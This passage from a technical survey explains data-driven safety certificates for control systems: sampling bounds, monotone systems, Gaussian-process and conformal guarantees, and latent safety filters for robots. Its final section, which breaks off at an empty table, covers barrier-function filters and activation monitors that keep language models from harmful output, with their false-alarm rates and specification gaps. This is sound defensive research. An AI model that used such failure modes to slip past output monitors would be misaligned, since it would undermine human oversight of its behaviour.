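Suppose the states fill a cube with sides of length 1 in n dimensions, and measure distance by the largest difference in any one variable. In the best case, the model is exactly right at every sample. The error then stays within ε up to a distance of ε/L from each sample, so each sample covers a small cube with sides of 2ε/L. Filling the unit cube takes

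(L / 2ε)ⁿ

samples. With L = 1 and ε = 0.05, that is 100 samples in two dimensions, a million in six and 10¹² in 12.

No placement of the samples reduces the number needed. With fewer samples, the small cubes cannot fill the space, so some state is further than ε/L from every sample. An error that is zero at the samples and grows at rate L away from them would be consistent with all the data and still exceed ε at that state.

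In practice the count is higher. If the error at the samples is 0.04, only 0.01 is left for the gaps between them, and covering six dimensions takes 50⁶ samples, or about 16 billion. Doubling L for safety multiplies the count by 64 in six dimensions and by 4,096 in 12.

Measurements cannot establish L either, because the steepest slope between any two samples is only a lower bound on L. An engineer who tests the brakes every ten metres along a road may miss a one-metre patch of ice, and the grip will then look constant. Researchers often estimate L from data anyway. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025) does this for networks of unknown subsystems, and its guarantee fails if the estimates are too low.

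Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, assume that L is known and learn a barrier directly from single steps of the system. They join the sampled states into simplices and let h be linear on each one. An optimiser then chooses the value of h at every corner so that

h(next state) > λ·h(x) + b·L·r,

where λ is a non-negative number chosen for each simplex, b bounds the slope of h, L is now the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, and r is the size of the simplex. The last term covers the states between the samples. On the boundary, where h = 0, the next state must therefore lie inside the set by more than b·L·r.

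Some safe sets cannot pass this test however dense the samples are. Under full braking, a car on the boundary of its exact safe set stays on the boundary, so the set fails. The cautious barrier h = d − v²/8 fails too, because a parked car touching the wall is on the boundary and does not move. Strong and colleagues acknowledge that their method can certify only sets whose boundary states move strictly inwards, and that it can return an empty set. In experiments with two state variables, the method found a larger set than a standard model-based method for one system and came close to the largest possible set for another. They report that building the triangulation becomes difficult beyond six dimensions, although recent methods reach 17.

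Samples can be sparser deep inside the set, where an error is less likely to carry the system out. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, work out by how much. Suppose that at every sample the next value of h is at least (1 − α)h + m, where α is between 0 and 1 and m is a margin. Moving a distance r from the sample changes the next value by at most L_h·L_f·r, where L_h and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of h and of the dynamics under the chosen controller. The next state is therefore still in the set if

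r ≤ (m + (1 − α)h) / (L_h·L_f).

With α = 0.1, m = 0.02, L_h = 1 and L_f = 2, every state near the boundary must be within 0.01 of a sample, but where h = 0.5 a distance of 0.235 is enough. The wider spacing helps less as the dimension grows because a larger share of the volume lies near the boundary. The outer tenth of a ball's radius contains 19 per cent of its volume in two dimensions and 65 per cent in ten.

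A larger m would allow wider spacing everywhere, but m cannot exceed α times the maximum of h. Above that limit, the next value of h would have to be higher than the maximum, so no set could satisfy the condition.

### What extra structure can save

Smoothness reduces the number of samples needed. If the error has s bounded derivatives, that number grows roughly as (1/ε)^(n/s). For six variables and ε = 10⁻⁴, ignoring constant factors, it is 10²⁴ for s = 1, 10¹² for s = 2 and 10,000 for s = 6. If the error depends on only k of the n variables, and the engineer knows which, k replaces n in the exponent. For example, a car's grip may depend on its speed and on how wet the road is, but not on its distance from a wall.

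Linear systems need far less data. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* describes methods that replace the equations with a single recorded run of the system. When the next state is Ax + Bu for unknown matrices A and B, a noise-free run determines both matrices if its states and controls vary enough. With ten state variables and two controls, 12 time steps can be enough, whereas the covering calculation with L = 1 and ε = 0.05 requires 10¹⁰ samples. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) extends the single-run approach to partly unknown nonlinear systems.

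These methods depend on choosing the right form for the equations. Suppose the next state is x − 0.1x³, but an engineer believes the system is linear and measures a step from 1 to 0.9. The fitted model multiplies x by 0.9 and predicts that every state shrinks towards zero. From x = 5, the real system jumps to −7.5 and then moves even further from zero. The second step of the recorded run ends at 0.827 rather than the 0.81 the linear model predicts, but measurement noise of 0.02 would hide the difference.

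Monotone systems also need few samples, because raising any starting value or input never lowers a later value. Let x̄ be the highest state in a box and ū the highest possible disturbance. If one step from x̄ under ū does not raise any variable, no state below x̄ can move above it, whatever the disturbance. A single measurement can therefore prove that the states below x̄ form a safe set, in any number of dimensions, as long as x̄ is below the failure set.

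Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) build on this idea in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*. They learn a barrier that is itself monotone, so they only have to check it at the highest and lowest corners of boxes. The table gives the number of simulator queries for some of their systems.

| System | State variables | Queries | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting populations | 2 | 9 | 5.2 |
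| Interacting populations | 100 | 107 | 10.1 |
| Ribosomes moving along RNA | 500 | 8,001 | 3,712 |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 542 |
| Oscillators linked like a power grid | 13,659 | 13,666 | 787 |

For comparison, a method based on Lipschitz constants used a million samples on the population model with two variables. With three, five and ten variables, it had 64 million samples and did not finish within 12 hours.

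Their theory also requires that raising any variable of a failure state gives another failure state. Motorway traffic meets this requirement, since failure there means that some section of road is too crowded. The car-and-wall example also meets it if the state includes the car's forward position instead of its distance to the wall. Two aircraft that must avoid each other do not meet it, because passing further left and passing further right are both safe.

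Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the resulting bounds can be useless. For the two agents from the discussion of small-gain reasoning, with influences of 1.2 and −1.2, the usual embedding gives bounds that grow without limit, even though the system is safe.

The method also requires starting the system from any state the analyst chooses. This is easy in a simulator but impossible for a real power grid, so the proof holds only for the simulator and does not cover model error, the difference between the simulator and the grid. The survey likewise describes methods that rely on Lipschitz constants or independent random samples as mainly suitable for simulators.

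### Gaussian processes and a bounded norm

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ for every input. σ is small near the measurements and grows with distance from them, so it shows where the predictions are least reliable. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) used this to let a controller learn without leaving a region that had already been certified.

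Their guarantee is that, with probability 1 − δ, the true next state lies within βσ of the prediction for all states and controls at once, where

β = B + 4s·√(I + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

Here s is the size of the measurement noise, and I measures how much the data could reveal about the unknown part of the dynamics. B is an upper limit on the norm of that unknown part. The norm is large for functions that are large or change sharply over short distances, such as one describing the effect of a narrow patch of ice.

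With B = 2, s = 0.1, I = 20 and δ = 0.01, β is about 4. Half of that is B, which the engineer has to assume. As with the Lipschitz constant, the measurements cannot confirm that B is high enough, because a sharp change between them would not appear in the data.

The experiment used a simulated pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. The motor is too weak to right the pendulum once it tilts too far. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction, and its controller was stable only in a small region. The algorithm alternated between taking measurements inside the certified region and retraining a neural network controller. After 50 measurements, the certified region was considerably larger and still lay inside the true one, which the researchers could compute because they had the simulator.

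In this experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 instead of using the formula, which gives very wide intervals. With this value, the bound is likely to hold at each state separately but not at all states together. A Gaussian variable stays within two standard deviations of its mean about 95 per cent of the time, so if the errors at 100 distant states were independent, the chance that all stayed within that range would be below 1 per cent. The result therefore supports the method, but the theorem does not cover it.

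The algorithm also has to check its safety condition on a grid of states, with an added Lipschitz margin to cover the states between grid points. A pendulum has only two state variables, but Berkenkamp and colleagues write that larger systems would need a grid that adapts to the problem.

### Conformal bounds and exchangeable samples

Conformal prediction avoids both the grid and the smoothness assumption. It requires the samples and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

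Suppose an engineer makes 99 test stops in the car and records how far the braking fell short of the model each time. If the next stop is exchangeable with these, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It is therefore no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error with a probability of at least 95 per cent. In general, for N samples and a permitted failure rate p, the bound is the recorded error with rank

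k = (N + 1)(1 − p), rounded up.

If the 95th error is 0.5 m/s², the engineer can rely on braking of at least 7.5 m/s² and needs 26.7 m to stop from 20 m/s. As with the earlier sampling bounds, the number of test stops needed does not depend on the number of state variables. But a failure rate of 5 per cent is far too high for brakes, and a rate of one in a million would take 999,999 test stops.

The 95 per cent is an average over all the sets of test stops the engineer might have made. For one particular set of 99 stops, the actual rate is typically about two percentage points higher or lower. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* mentions variants that give a guarantee for the particular set, similar to the statistical guarantees for learned safe sets.

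Exchangeability fails easily when the data come from a moving system. If the engineer makes the stops one after another and the brakes heat up, later stops are worse than earlier ones, and the next is likely to be worse still. Successive moments of one run are not exchangeable either, since each depends on the one before. A common solution is to record only the largest error in each run. The bound then covers whole runs, but a run with a thousand measurements counts as a single sample.

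### When the new controller leaves the data

Even exchangeable samples depend on the controller that produced them. Engineers usually learn a model to design a better controller, which will take the system to different states.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that trains mainly in a warehouse's central corridor. Its learned model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe and fast, so the robot starts taking it. Forklifts also use the shortcut, but they do not appear in the data. According to Delgrange, current estimates of model error often assume that the data distribution stays fixed or that the robot has explored every state, and neither assumption holds once the controller changes.

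If the new controller visits no group of states more than c times as often as the old one, a failure rate of p under the old controller becomes at most cp under the new one. If the old controller took the shortcut once in a thousand runs and the new one takes it every time, c is at least 1,000, so a certified failure rate of 0.1 per cent no longer rules out failure on every run.

This is more likely than by chance because the design process selects for the model's errors. A route that the model wrongly rates as safe and fast scores better than a slower route that it rates correctly. The same selection effect inflates learned value functions. Fresh data from the new controller restore the bound for that controller, but each redesign requires another set of tests.

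Lipschitz and Gaussian-process bounds avoid this weakness if their assumptions hold, because they apply to each state regardless of which controller led there. Far from the data they become too wide to certify anything, so an unexplored shortcut would remain uncertified. Berkenkamp and colleagues use this property to expand the certified region gradually. Their algorithm tries only actions whose worst predicted outcome stays inside the region, and among these it measures where the prediction is most uncertain. It must start with a controller that is safe near the target, and it can only learn about states it can reach without leaving the region.

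Delgrange suggests a different rule, safe policy improvement, which accepts a new controller only if it does at least as well as the old one under every model that fits the data. The robot would keep to the corridor as long as at least one of those models included forklifts in the shortcut. So far the rule works mainly for small problems with a finite list of states, and even these require a lot of data.

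## Safety filters for robots that predict from camera images

In the systems described so far, engineers chose the state variables, even when they had to learn the dynamics from data. The racing car that steered by overhead pictures still had a state described by eight known variables. Engineers have no such list of variables for a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. Whether the sweets spill depends on the folds of the bag, its friction against the gripper and where each sweet lies, and nobody has usable equations for these.

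In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built what they call a latent safety filter for this task by learning the state, the dynamics and the failure set from camera images. The filter can suffer from model error, approximation error and a specification gap, and later studies have examined all three.

### Four learned parts

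For the bag of sweets, the filter works as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the camera images into a latent state, a list of numbers that the rest of the system uses in place of the images. Nakamura and colleagues used an existing image network, DINOv2, which describes an image by 384 numbers for each of 256 patches, or 98,304 in all.
2. A world model predicts the next latent state from the last few and the robot's action. Its training data were 1,300 recorded trajectories: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of lifts without a spill and 150 of lifts with one.
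3. A classifier gives each latent state z a score l(z), which is negative for failures. It learned from images in which people had marked visible spills.
4. Reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, trains a value function V(z) and a safety controller. All the trials take place inside the world model's predictions, so the robot spills nothing at this stage.

Fifteen times a second, the world model predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to. If V at that state is at or below a threshold, the safety controller takes over.

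The value function approximately solves

V(z) = (1 − γ)·l(z) + γ·min( l(z), max over a of E[V(next z)] ),

where a is the action, E is an average over the world model's predictions, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. With γ = 1 and a single prediction for each action, this is the recursion for the car and the wall without a disturbance.

Both changes make the result less strict than a safe set. Averaging over predictions lets a good outcome offset a bad one, as in the aircraft tables, and the discount gives distant failures less weight. Suppose the classifier scores safe states +1 and failures −1, and the robot is certain to fail in k steps. Then V = 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, V is positive when k is 69 or more, so a state counts as safe even if failure is certain in nearly five seconds. A threshold above zero, such as the 0.3 used on the robot, raises this limit to about 100 steps.

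Unlike the car's margin, which is in metres, the scores have no physical unit. Training only pushes scores for safe images above a small positive number and scores for failures below the negative of that number, so a score of 0.3 does not show how close the robot is to causing a spill.

### Measured results

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that has to steer around an obstacle. The car has three state variables, and a grid computation gives its safe set almost exactly. The latent filter received only an image and the car's heading, yet it classed 1.4 per cent of the unsafe states as safe, while a filter trained in the same way on the true state misclassified 5 per cent. The latent filter's safety controller avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states. All 250 were truly safe, so the ten collisions came from errors in learning.

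In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling either. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. In one unsafe run, the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, after the blocks had fallen, but the value function was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

The table gives results from 50 runs per method. The unfiltered controller's training already included a penalty for toppling. The risk filter, an earlier method, estimates the chance that an action will lead to a future violation and blocks the action if that chance is above a set limit.

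| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk filter, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk filter, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

For the real bag of sweets, the researchers deliberately trained a bad controller on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet. With so few runs, four failures are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 8 and 55 per cent. A well-trained controller spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

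Latent filters can be used where methods with proofs cannot. A reachability calculation needs a failure set and dynamics, and nobody can write down either for a spill from a soft bag. But people can recognise a spill in a picture, and the filter needs only those labels, not demonstrations of how to recover. The same filter protected a human operator and two different learned controllers without retraining. Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation "currently lacks formal assurances", because errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function can combine. Even an exact solution would ensure safety only in the model's version of the world.

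### When the world model is wrong

The filter kept working when the researchers changed the colour of the bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer and more papery than the original. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder encoded the new bags as similar to the original, while the world model's training data didn't show how they move.

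World models can also hallucinate, meaning that they make predictions that look plausible but are badly wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that must avoid a rectangular zone. No car entered the zone in the training data. For actions that would take the car into the zone, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe position elsewhere. A value function trained on such predictions learns that driving into the zone is harmless.

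Their remedy is to treat uncertain predictions as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent state, each giving a range of outcomes, and measure how much the networks disagree:

u = (uncertainty of all the predictions pooled) − (average uncertainty of each network).

If every network predicts the same coin toss, the two terms are equal and u is zero. If each confidently predicts something different, u is large. The measure therefore separates missing knowledge from ordinary randomness. The classifier's score then becomes

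min( l(z), κ(ε − u) ),

where κ is a positive scaling factor. The score is negative if the state is a known failure or if u exceeds the threshold ε. The rest of the method is unchanged, so the safety controller learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known failures.

It matters that u depends on the current state and the action, because a hallucinated next state can look ordinary. In a test where the training data included no failures, a detector that examined only the predicted latent state recognised 56 per cent of the unsafe states, while the disagreement measure recognised 95 per cent.

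In a larger simulated task, a robot had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top one resting on the bottom one. Over 1,000 random starts, it failed in 41 per cent of runs without a filter, 30 per cent with the original latent filter and 20 per cent with the new one. These results are much stronger evidence that latent filters reduce failures than the 50 toppling runs were. However, the new filter overrode 38 per cent of actions, compared with 7 per cent for the original, and the share of runs that ended without success or failure rose from 1 to 8 per cent. The new filter also reduced collapses when a real robot replayed 50 recorded failures at the game Jenga.

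Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε by conformal prediction on recorded runs, which gives it a statistical guarantee. If both tolerances are 5 per cent, for example, there is at least a 95 per cent probability that a new run like those in the training data will have at most 5 per cent of its steps flagged as unfamiliar. The guarantee limits false alarms, but it does not bound how many unfamiliar situations go undetected or how often the robot fails.

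Disagreement is also a poor signal when all the networks make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, added a slippery patch to the simulated car's course, where the car travelled 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks had all learned the same normal speed, so they agreed, and the uncertainty-aware filter let the car collide. A rival method checks whether the value function is consistent with its own training target. It failed too, because the function and the target had both come from the same wrong model.

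Their filter instead measures the error directly, by comparing each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the new image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, and judges the proposed action by the lowest value of V it can find within that radius. With the settings used on the robot, an error outside the radius lowers the permitted miss rate by 4 percentage points, which widens later radii, and an error inside raises the rate by 1 point. A cap keeps the search from going too far from the prediction.

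On the slippery patch the error rose at once, and the filter steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal then tested their filter on 480 replays of recorded successes and failures by a real robot arm, which had to use a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the images reached the model ten frames late, about two thirds of a second, their filter rescued twice as many failed throws as the best older filter. In a simulated task with deliberately mismatched models, the uncertainty-aware filter had the fewest failures but often stalled, while Cao and Bansal's filter completed the task more often.

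The theorem in this study is about the radius. With probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius is at most

α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(Tλ),

where T is the number of steps, λ sets how fast the radius adapts, and the α terms are chosen tolerances. On the real robot, α was 0.2, λ was 0.05 and the other two tolerances were 0.25. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, the bound comes to 56 per cent. In other words, with 75 per cent confidence, the error stays within the radius on at least 44 per cent of steps. Even on those steps V may be wrong, or the search may miss its lowest point. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not hold once the filter starts to intervene. Cao and Bansal say that the method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee, since an error has to show up before the filter can respond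 to it.

### Two real states with the same latent state

An observed prediction error can reveal only mistakes about information the encoder keeps. Suppose a camera system encodes a car's distance from the wall but not its speed. Two cars are 60 m from the wall, one at 20 m/s and the other at 30 m/s, and each driver proposes to coast for half a second. With maximum braking of 8 m/s², the slower car will then have 50 m left and need 25 m to stop, while the faster one will have 45 m left and need 56 m. The filter receives the same distance and the same proposal for both cars, so it cannot distinguish the safe proposal from the one that leads to a crash.

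If two cars moving at different speeds produce the same camera image, a filter that sees only that image must treat them the same way. It can let both coast, in which case the faster one crashes, or make both brake, although the slower one doesn't need to. A larger network, a better value function or a different threshold cannot separate the two cases. A second image would help here, because the change in distance reveals the speed. Some other hidden quantities don't affect the images until it is too late to prevent a failure.

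Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) created two such cases on a real robot in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* In one, the robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C, which an ordinary camera cannot measure. A filter that also had a thermal camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while a filter with only the ordinary camera failed to lift it in 17. A classifier using the ordinary camera's images was still right 87 per cent of the time, but most of the wax images were safe, so the accuracy score would have hidden the problem. An estimate of how much the images reveal about safety was 22 per cent of the maximum for the ordinary images and 80 per cent for the thermal images.

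The researchers then trained a world model to predict thermal images from ordinary ones, and removed the thermal camera before the test. The filter using this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The ordinary images still contained little information about temperature, and the filter intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the one with a thermal camera. It seems to have learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but not how to tell when the wax was about to overheat.

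In the other case, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could detect a spill but could not show beforehand whether the bottle held rice. With only the camera, the model gave a failure probability below 20 per cent to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. With a touch sensor on the gripper, it made this mistake once in 50 trials.

Kim and colleagues used 50 recorded spills to set thresholds that should let through about 12 per cent of spills if new trials are exchangeable with the recorded ones. The table shows how often each filter allowed the robot to pour in 50 trials per bottle.

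| Filter's sensors | Full bottle (unsafe) | Empty bottle (safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Calibration made the two filters about equally safe, but the one without touch had to block 82 per cent of harmless pours because it could not distinguish them from spills.

### Information that the encoder throws away

Better sensors are not always enough, because an encoder can discard what the camera captured. World models are usually trained to predict accurately, which may not require every detail that matters for safety. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), notes that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable needed to choose a safe action.

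*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this loss in a simulated maze. A planner pushes a ball towards a goal, and a block stands somewhere in the way. The block is visible in the images, but the ball's position and speed sensors do not detect it. If the filter rejects a push, the ball brakes.

One way to compare encoders is to group similar latent states and actions into cells and measure the overlap, which is the share of safe actions that fall in the same cell as an unsafe one. Suppose a cell contains nine safe pushes and one that hits the block. A filter that makes one decision per cell can stop the unsafe push only by refusing all ten. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter must refuse to stop every recorded unsafe action. Real filters can make finer distinctions within a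 cell, so the overlap does not set a limit for every filter.

The study compares three designs. One uses the world model's latent state, one adds safety labels to the world model's training, and one trains a separate encoder on safety labels alone. For each, the researchers set the threshold so that the filter should miss at most 2 per cent of hazards.

| Latent state used | Overlap | Hazards allowed | Block hazards allowed | Safe actions refused |
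|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The world model's encoder kept almost no information about the block. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so the same push was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter on the world model's latent state treated both scenes the same in every pair, rejecting the push in 484 pairs and allowing it in 116. The filter with a separate encoder classified both scenes correctly in 86 per cent of pairs.

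Without a filter, the planner reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals, but 48 per cent of all episodes ended in contact with a wall or the block. A filter that used a separate safety encoder cut this to 7 per cent, and the planner reached just as many goals. A filter that used the world model's own latent state cut it to 4 per cent, but rejected so many actions that the planner reached only 39 per cent of the goals.

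A hazardous action gets past the filter with a probability of at most 2 per cent, if it comes from the same distribution as the calibration hazards. Like the earlier statistical guarantees, this one is an average. Most hazards in the maze did not involve the block, so a filter could meet the limit while allowing more than 15 per cent of the pushes that hit the block. The calibration actions were also random, so the guarantee does not cover actions chosen by a planner. Mootz and colleagues leave that extension for future work.

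### Why a latent certificate does not certify the robot

A robot could still be unsafe even if researchers proved a barrier certificate for its latent dynamics without any approximation. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) shows this with a cart that balances a pole and has to stay within 2 m of the centre of its track. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and rate of rotation but drops the cart's position and speed. Without friction, the pole's motion does not depend on the cart's position or speed, so a latent model can predict the pole's motion exactly while containing no information about whether the cart is within its 2 m limit.

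Two runs start with the pole at the same angle. In one, the cart is at rest in the centre, and in the other it is 1.5 m along the track and moving outwards. The latent states match at every moment, so the controller pushes both carts identically. One leaves the track after 1.8 seconds, and the other leaves at the opposite end after 9 seconds. Even a monitor that stores the whole history of latent states and pushes cannot distinguish the runs, and with an exact latent model the prediction error stays at zero.

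A latent certificate can carry over to the real system if the hidden part is limited. Let h be the true safety margin. Mootz and colleagues prove that if the latent barrier starts high enough and never overstates safety at a chosen reference state for each latent state, then

h ≥ −(L·e/c + D)

at all times. Here e is the largest error in the latent model, L is the steepest slope of the barrier, and c is the rate constant in the barrier condition. D is the furthest that true safety can fall below the reference among reachable states with the same latent state. Because the right-hand side is negative or zero, the result becomes a proof of safety only if the designer shrinks the latent safe set by both terms and verifies the barrier condition again.

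In one example, the latent model is exact and the barrier value is 0.5, but a hidden variable can lower the true margin by 0.4, leaving 0.1. If the hidden variable settles more slowly, it can grow larger and push the true margin below zero while the barrier value is still 0.5. If it grows without limit and the true margin keeps falling as it does, no latent certificate exists.

They also trained 60 small encoders for the cart and pole, half with an extra objective that made the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. The extra objective reduced the median estimate of D from 0.80 to 0.03. The estimated bound left a usable safe region for 29 of the 30 encoders trained with the extra objective and for none of the others they could assess. Model error did not reveal this difference, and neither did ordinary tests, in which 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track.

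These estimates come from samples, so they do not certify any of the encoders. They also require the true state, which was available for a simulated cart with four variables. For a bag of sweets, nobody knows the true state, so D cannot be calculated this way.

### What the failure classifier was shown

A learned failure set depends on how the classifier's training data were labelled. For the bag, the labels covered only visible spills, so a torn bag that spilled nothing would have counted as safe. In the rice experiment, a spill meant more than five grains. In the wax experiment, failure depended on the average temperature of the wax, which can stay below the limit while one spot overheats. The maze study had a clearer error, because its encoders and classifiers learned from early labels that included contacts while the ball was braking but omitted those during the push. The researchers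 corrected the labels for calibration and testing but did not retrain the encoders and classifiers.

The filters above also use a failure set fixed during training, so a new constraint requires a new value function. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the constraint at run time with an image of what the robot should avoid. The filter measures how similar the current latent state is to the image's latent state, and treats any similarity above a set threshold as a failure. Training uses random images from the world model's data as constraints, so one value function learns to handle many of them.

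In a simulated driving task, a filter based on raw similarity between latent states classed 48 per cent of the unsafe states as safe. The researchers therefore trained another small network to extract the features relevant to failure, which cut the figure to 8 per cent. The figure was 4 per cent for a filter built for one fixed obstacle, so the more flexible filter was somewhat less accurate.

Agrawal and colleagues tested an image-based filter on a real robot that swept chocolates across a table, using an image to show where the chocolates must not go. In 30 replayed runs, the chocolates came closer than the permitted distance in under 2 per cent of the recorded states. The researchers also trained three conventional latent filters, each for one region of the table. When the forbidden area lay between two of these regions, the image-based filter detected it, but none of the conventional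 filters did.

An image is easier to supply than an equation, but it does not show which of its features matter. A photograph of chocolates near the edge of a table could mean "keep chocolates away from here" or "keep the brush away from here". In this system, the extra network's training labels determine which meaning applies. Those labels compared only the positions of the objects being swept, so a user with a different concern would have to provide new ones. Agrawal and colleagues also limit their claims to constraint images of a kind included in the world model's training data.

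The study's guarantee covers the similarity measure. In the main robot experiment, if the user would call a new pair of images similar, the measure classifies them as similar with a probability of at least 90 per cent, assuming the pair is exchangeable with the calibration pairs. The filter then applies the same threshold to the value function, assuming that the errors from reinforcement learning are small. The study does not bound those errors, so the 90 per cent guarantee covers recognising a forbidden state but not avoiding one.

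## Reachability and barrier functions inside language models

Since 2024, several groups have treated text generation as a dynamical system and applied barrier functions and reachability to try to keep language models away from harmful output, as a safety filter keeps a car away from a wall. The rule that takes a model from one word to the next doesn't have to be learned, as a robot has to learn how a bag of sweets moves, because the computer that generates the text already computes it exactly.

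A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, then selects one and appends it. In control terms, the text so far is the state, the model supplies the dynamics, and the failure set contains the texts that a classifier rates as harmful. The control can be a change to the token probabilities or to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it uses to compute those probabilities.

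The text grows with every token, so this state has no fixed dimension. The model's cache, which stores activations for all earlier tokens, also grows. Some studies use the growing state, and others replace it with a fixed-length list.

### Filtering the next token

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, kept the text itself as the state. Their function h comes from an existing sentiment classifier and equals the score for "positive" minus the higher of the scores for "negative" and "neutral". The failure set is therefore all text that is not positive, a harmless stand-in for toxicity. For each candidate token t, the filter runs the classifier on the extended text and rejects the token unless

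h(x + t) ≥ (1 − α)·h(x).

This is the barrier condition in discrete steps. If h is 0.5 and α is 0.3, the extended text must score at least 0.35. With α = 1, it only has to score at least zero, which amounts to a plain blocklist. The filter checks tokens from most to least probable until it finds 30 allowed ones, then samples from those.

Miyaoka and Inoue write that the filter guarantees desirable text. This holds for any prompt if the opening scores at least zero and an allowed token always exists, because the filter checks every extension directly. They do not prove that such a token always exists, so h may not be a true control barrier function. The guarantee also covers only the classifier's score. One sample that passed the blocklist version included the line "The world is too great and your work is too tiny," addressed to a young researcher.

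A later experiment roughly measures this specification gap. In *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) prompted Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) with 50 openings from Reddit that it had previously continued in a non-positive way. A different language model then scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Filter | Tokens rejected per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
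|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| α = 1 (blocklist) | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| α = 0.6 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| α = 0 (h may never fall) | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

The filter allows only text that its own classifier rates as positive, yet the second model scored most of the filtered text as only somewhat more positive than before. Text from the strictest setting scored higher, but one sample ended in a string of cheerful hashtags.

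Also, the classifier was trained on complete texts, but the filter applies it to unfinished ones. The filter may therefore reject "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" at the word "clumsy". A second version evaluates three tokens at a time, which gives later words some chance to change the classification before the filter rejects the sentence.

A much simpler system offers the same assurance by generating the whole reply, running the classifier once and releasing the reply only if it passes. The barrier adds a way to find an acceptable reply instead of refusing.

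### A value function on activations

In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) wanted to detect harmful text before a language model produces it. They define the state as the activations at the model's twentieth layer for the latest token, which are 1,536 numbers in Qwen2-1.5B and 4,096 in Llama2-7b. The margin is 0.5 minus the probability that the text so far is offensive, as estimated by a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets.

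The method assumes that the model always picks the most probable token, so each prompt has only one possible reply. The value of a state is the lowest margin in the rest of the reply if the filter does not intervene. A neural network learns this value from recorded replies, using the same discounted recursion as the latent safety filters for robots. When the value falls to a threshold, the filter tries random changes to the activations within a radius R and applies the one with the highest learned value.

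On Llama2-7b, the monitor caught 98 per cent of offensive replies and wrongly flagged 25 per cent of inoffensive ones. If 10 per cent of replies are offensive, as in the study's mix of prompts, about 70 per cent of alarms are false. Both baselines did far worse. SAP, which draws flat boundaries around safe activations, flagged almost everything, and RE-Control, which learns a value function for the end of the reply, flagged almost nothing.

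The next table shows the effect of steering on all prompts. Coherence measures how similar the reply is to the prompt.

| Model | Offensive replies, before → after | Coherence, before → after |
|---|---|---|
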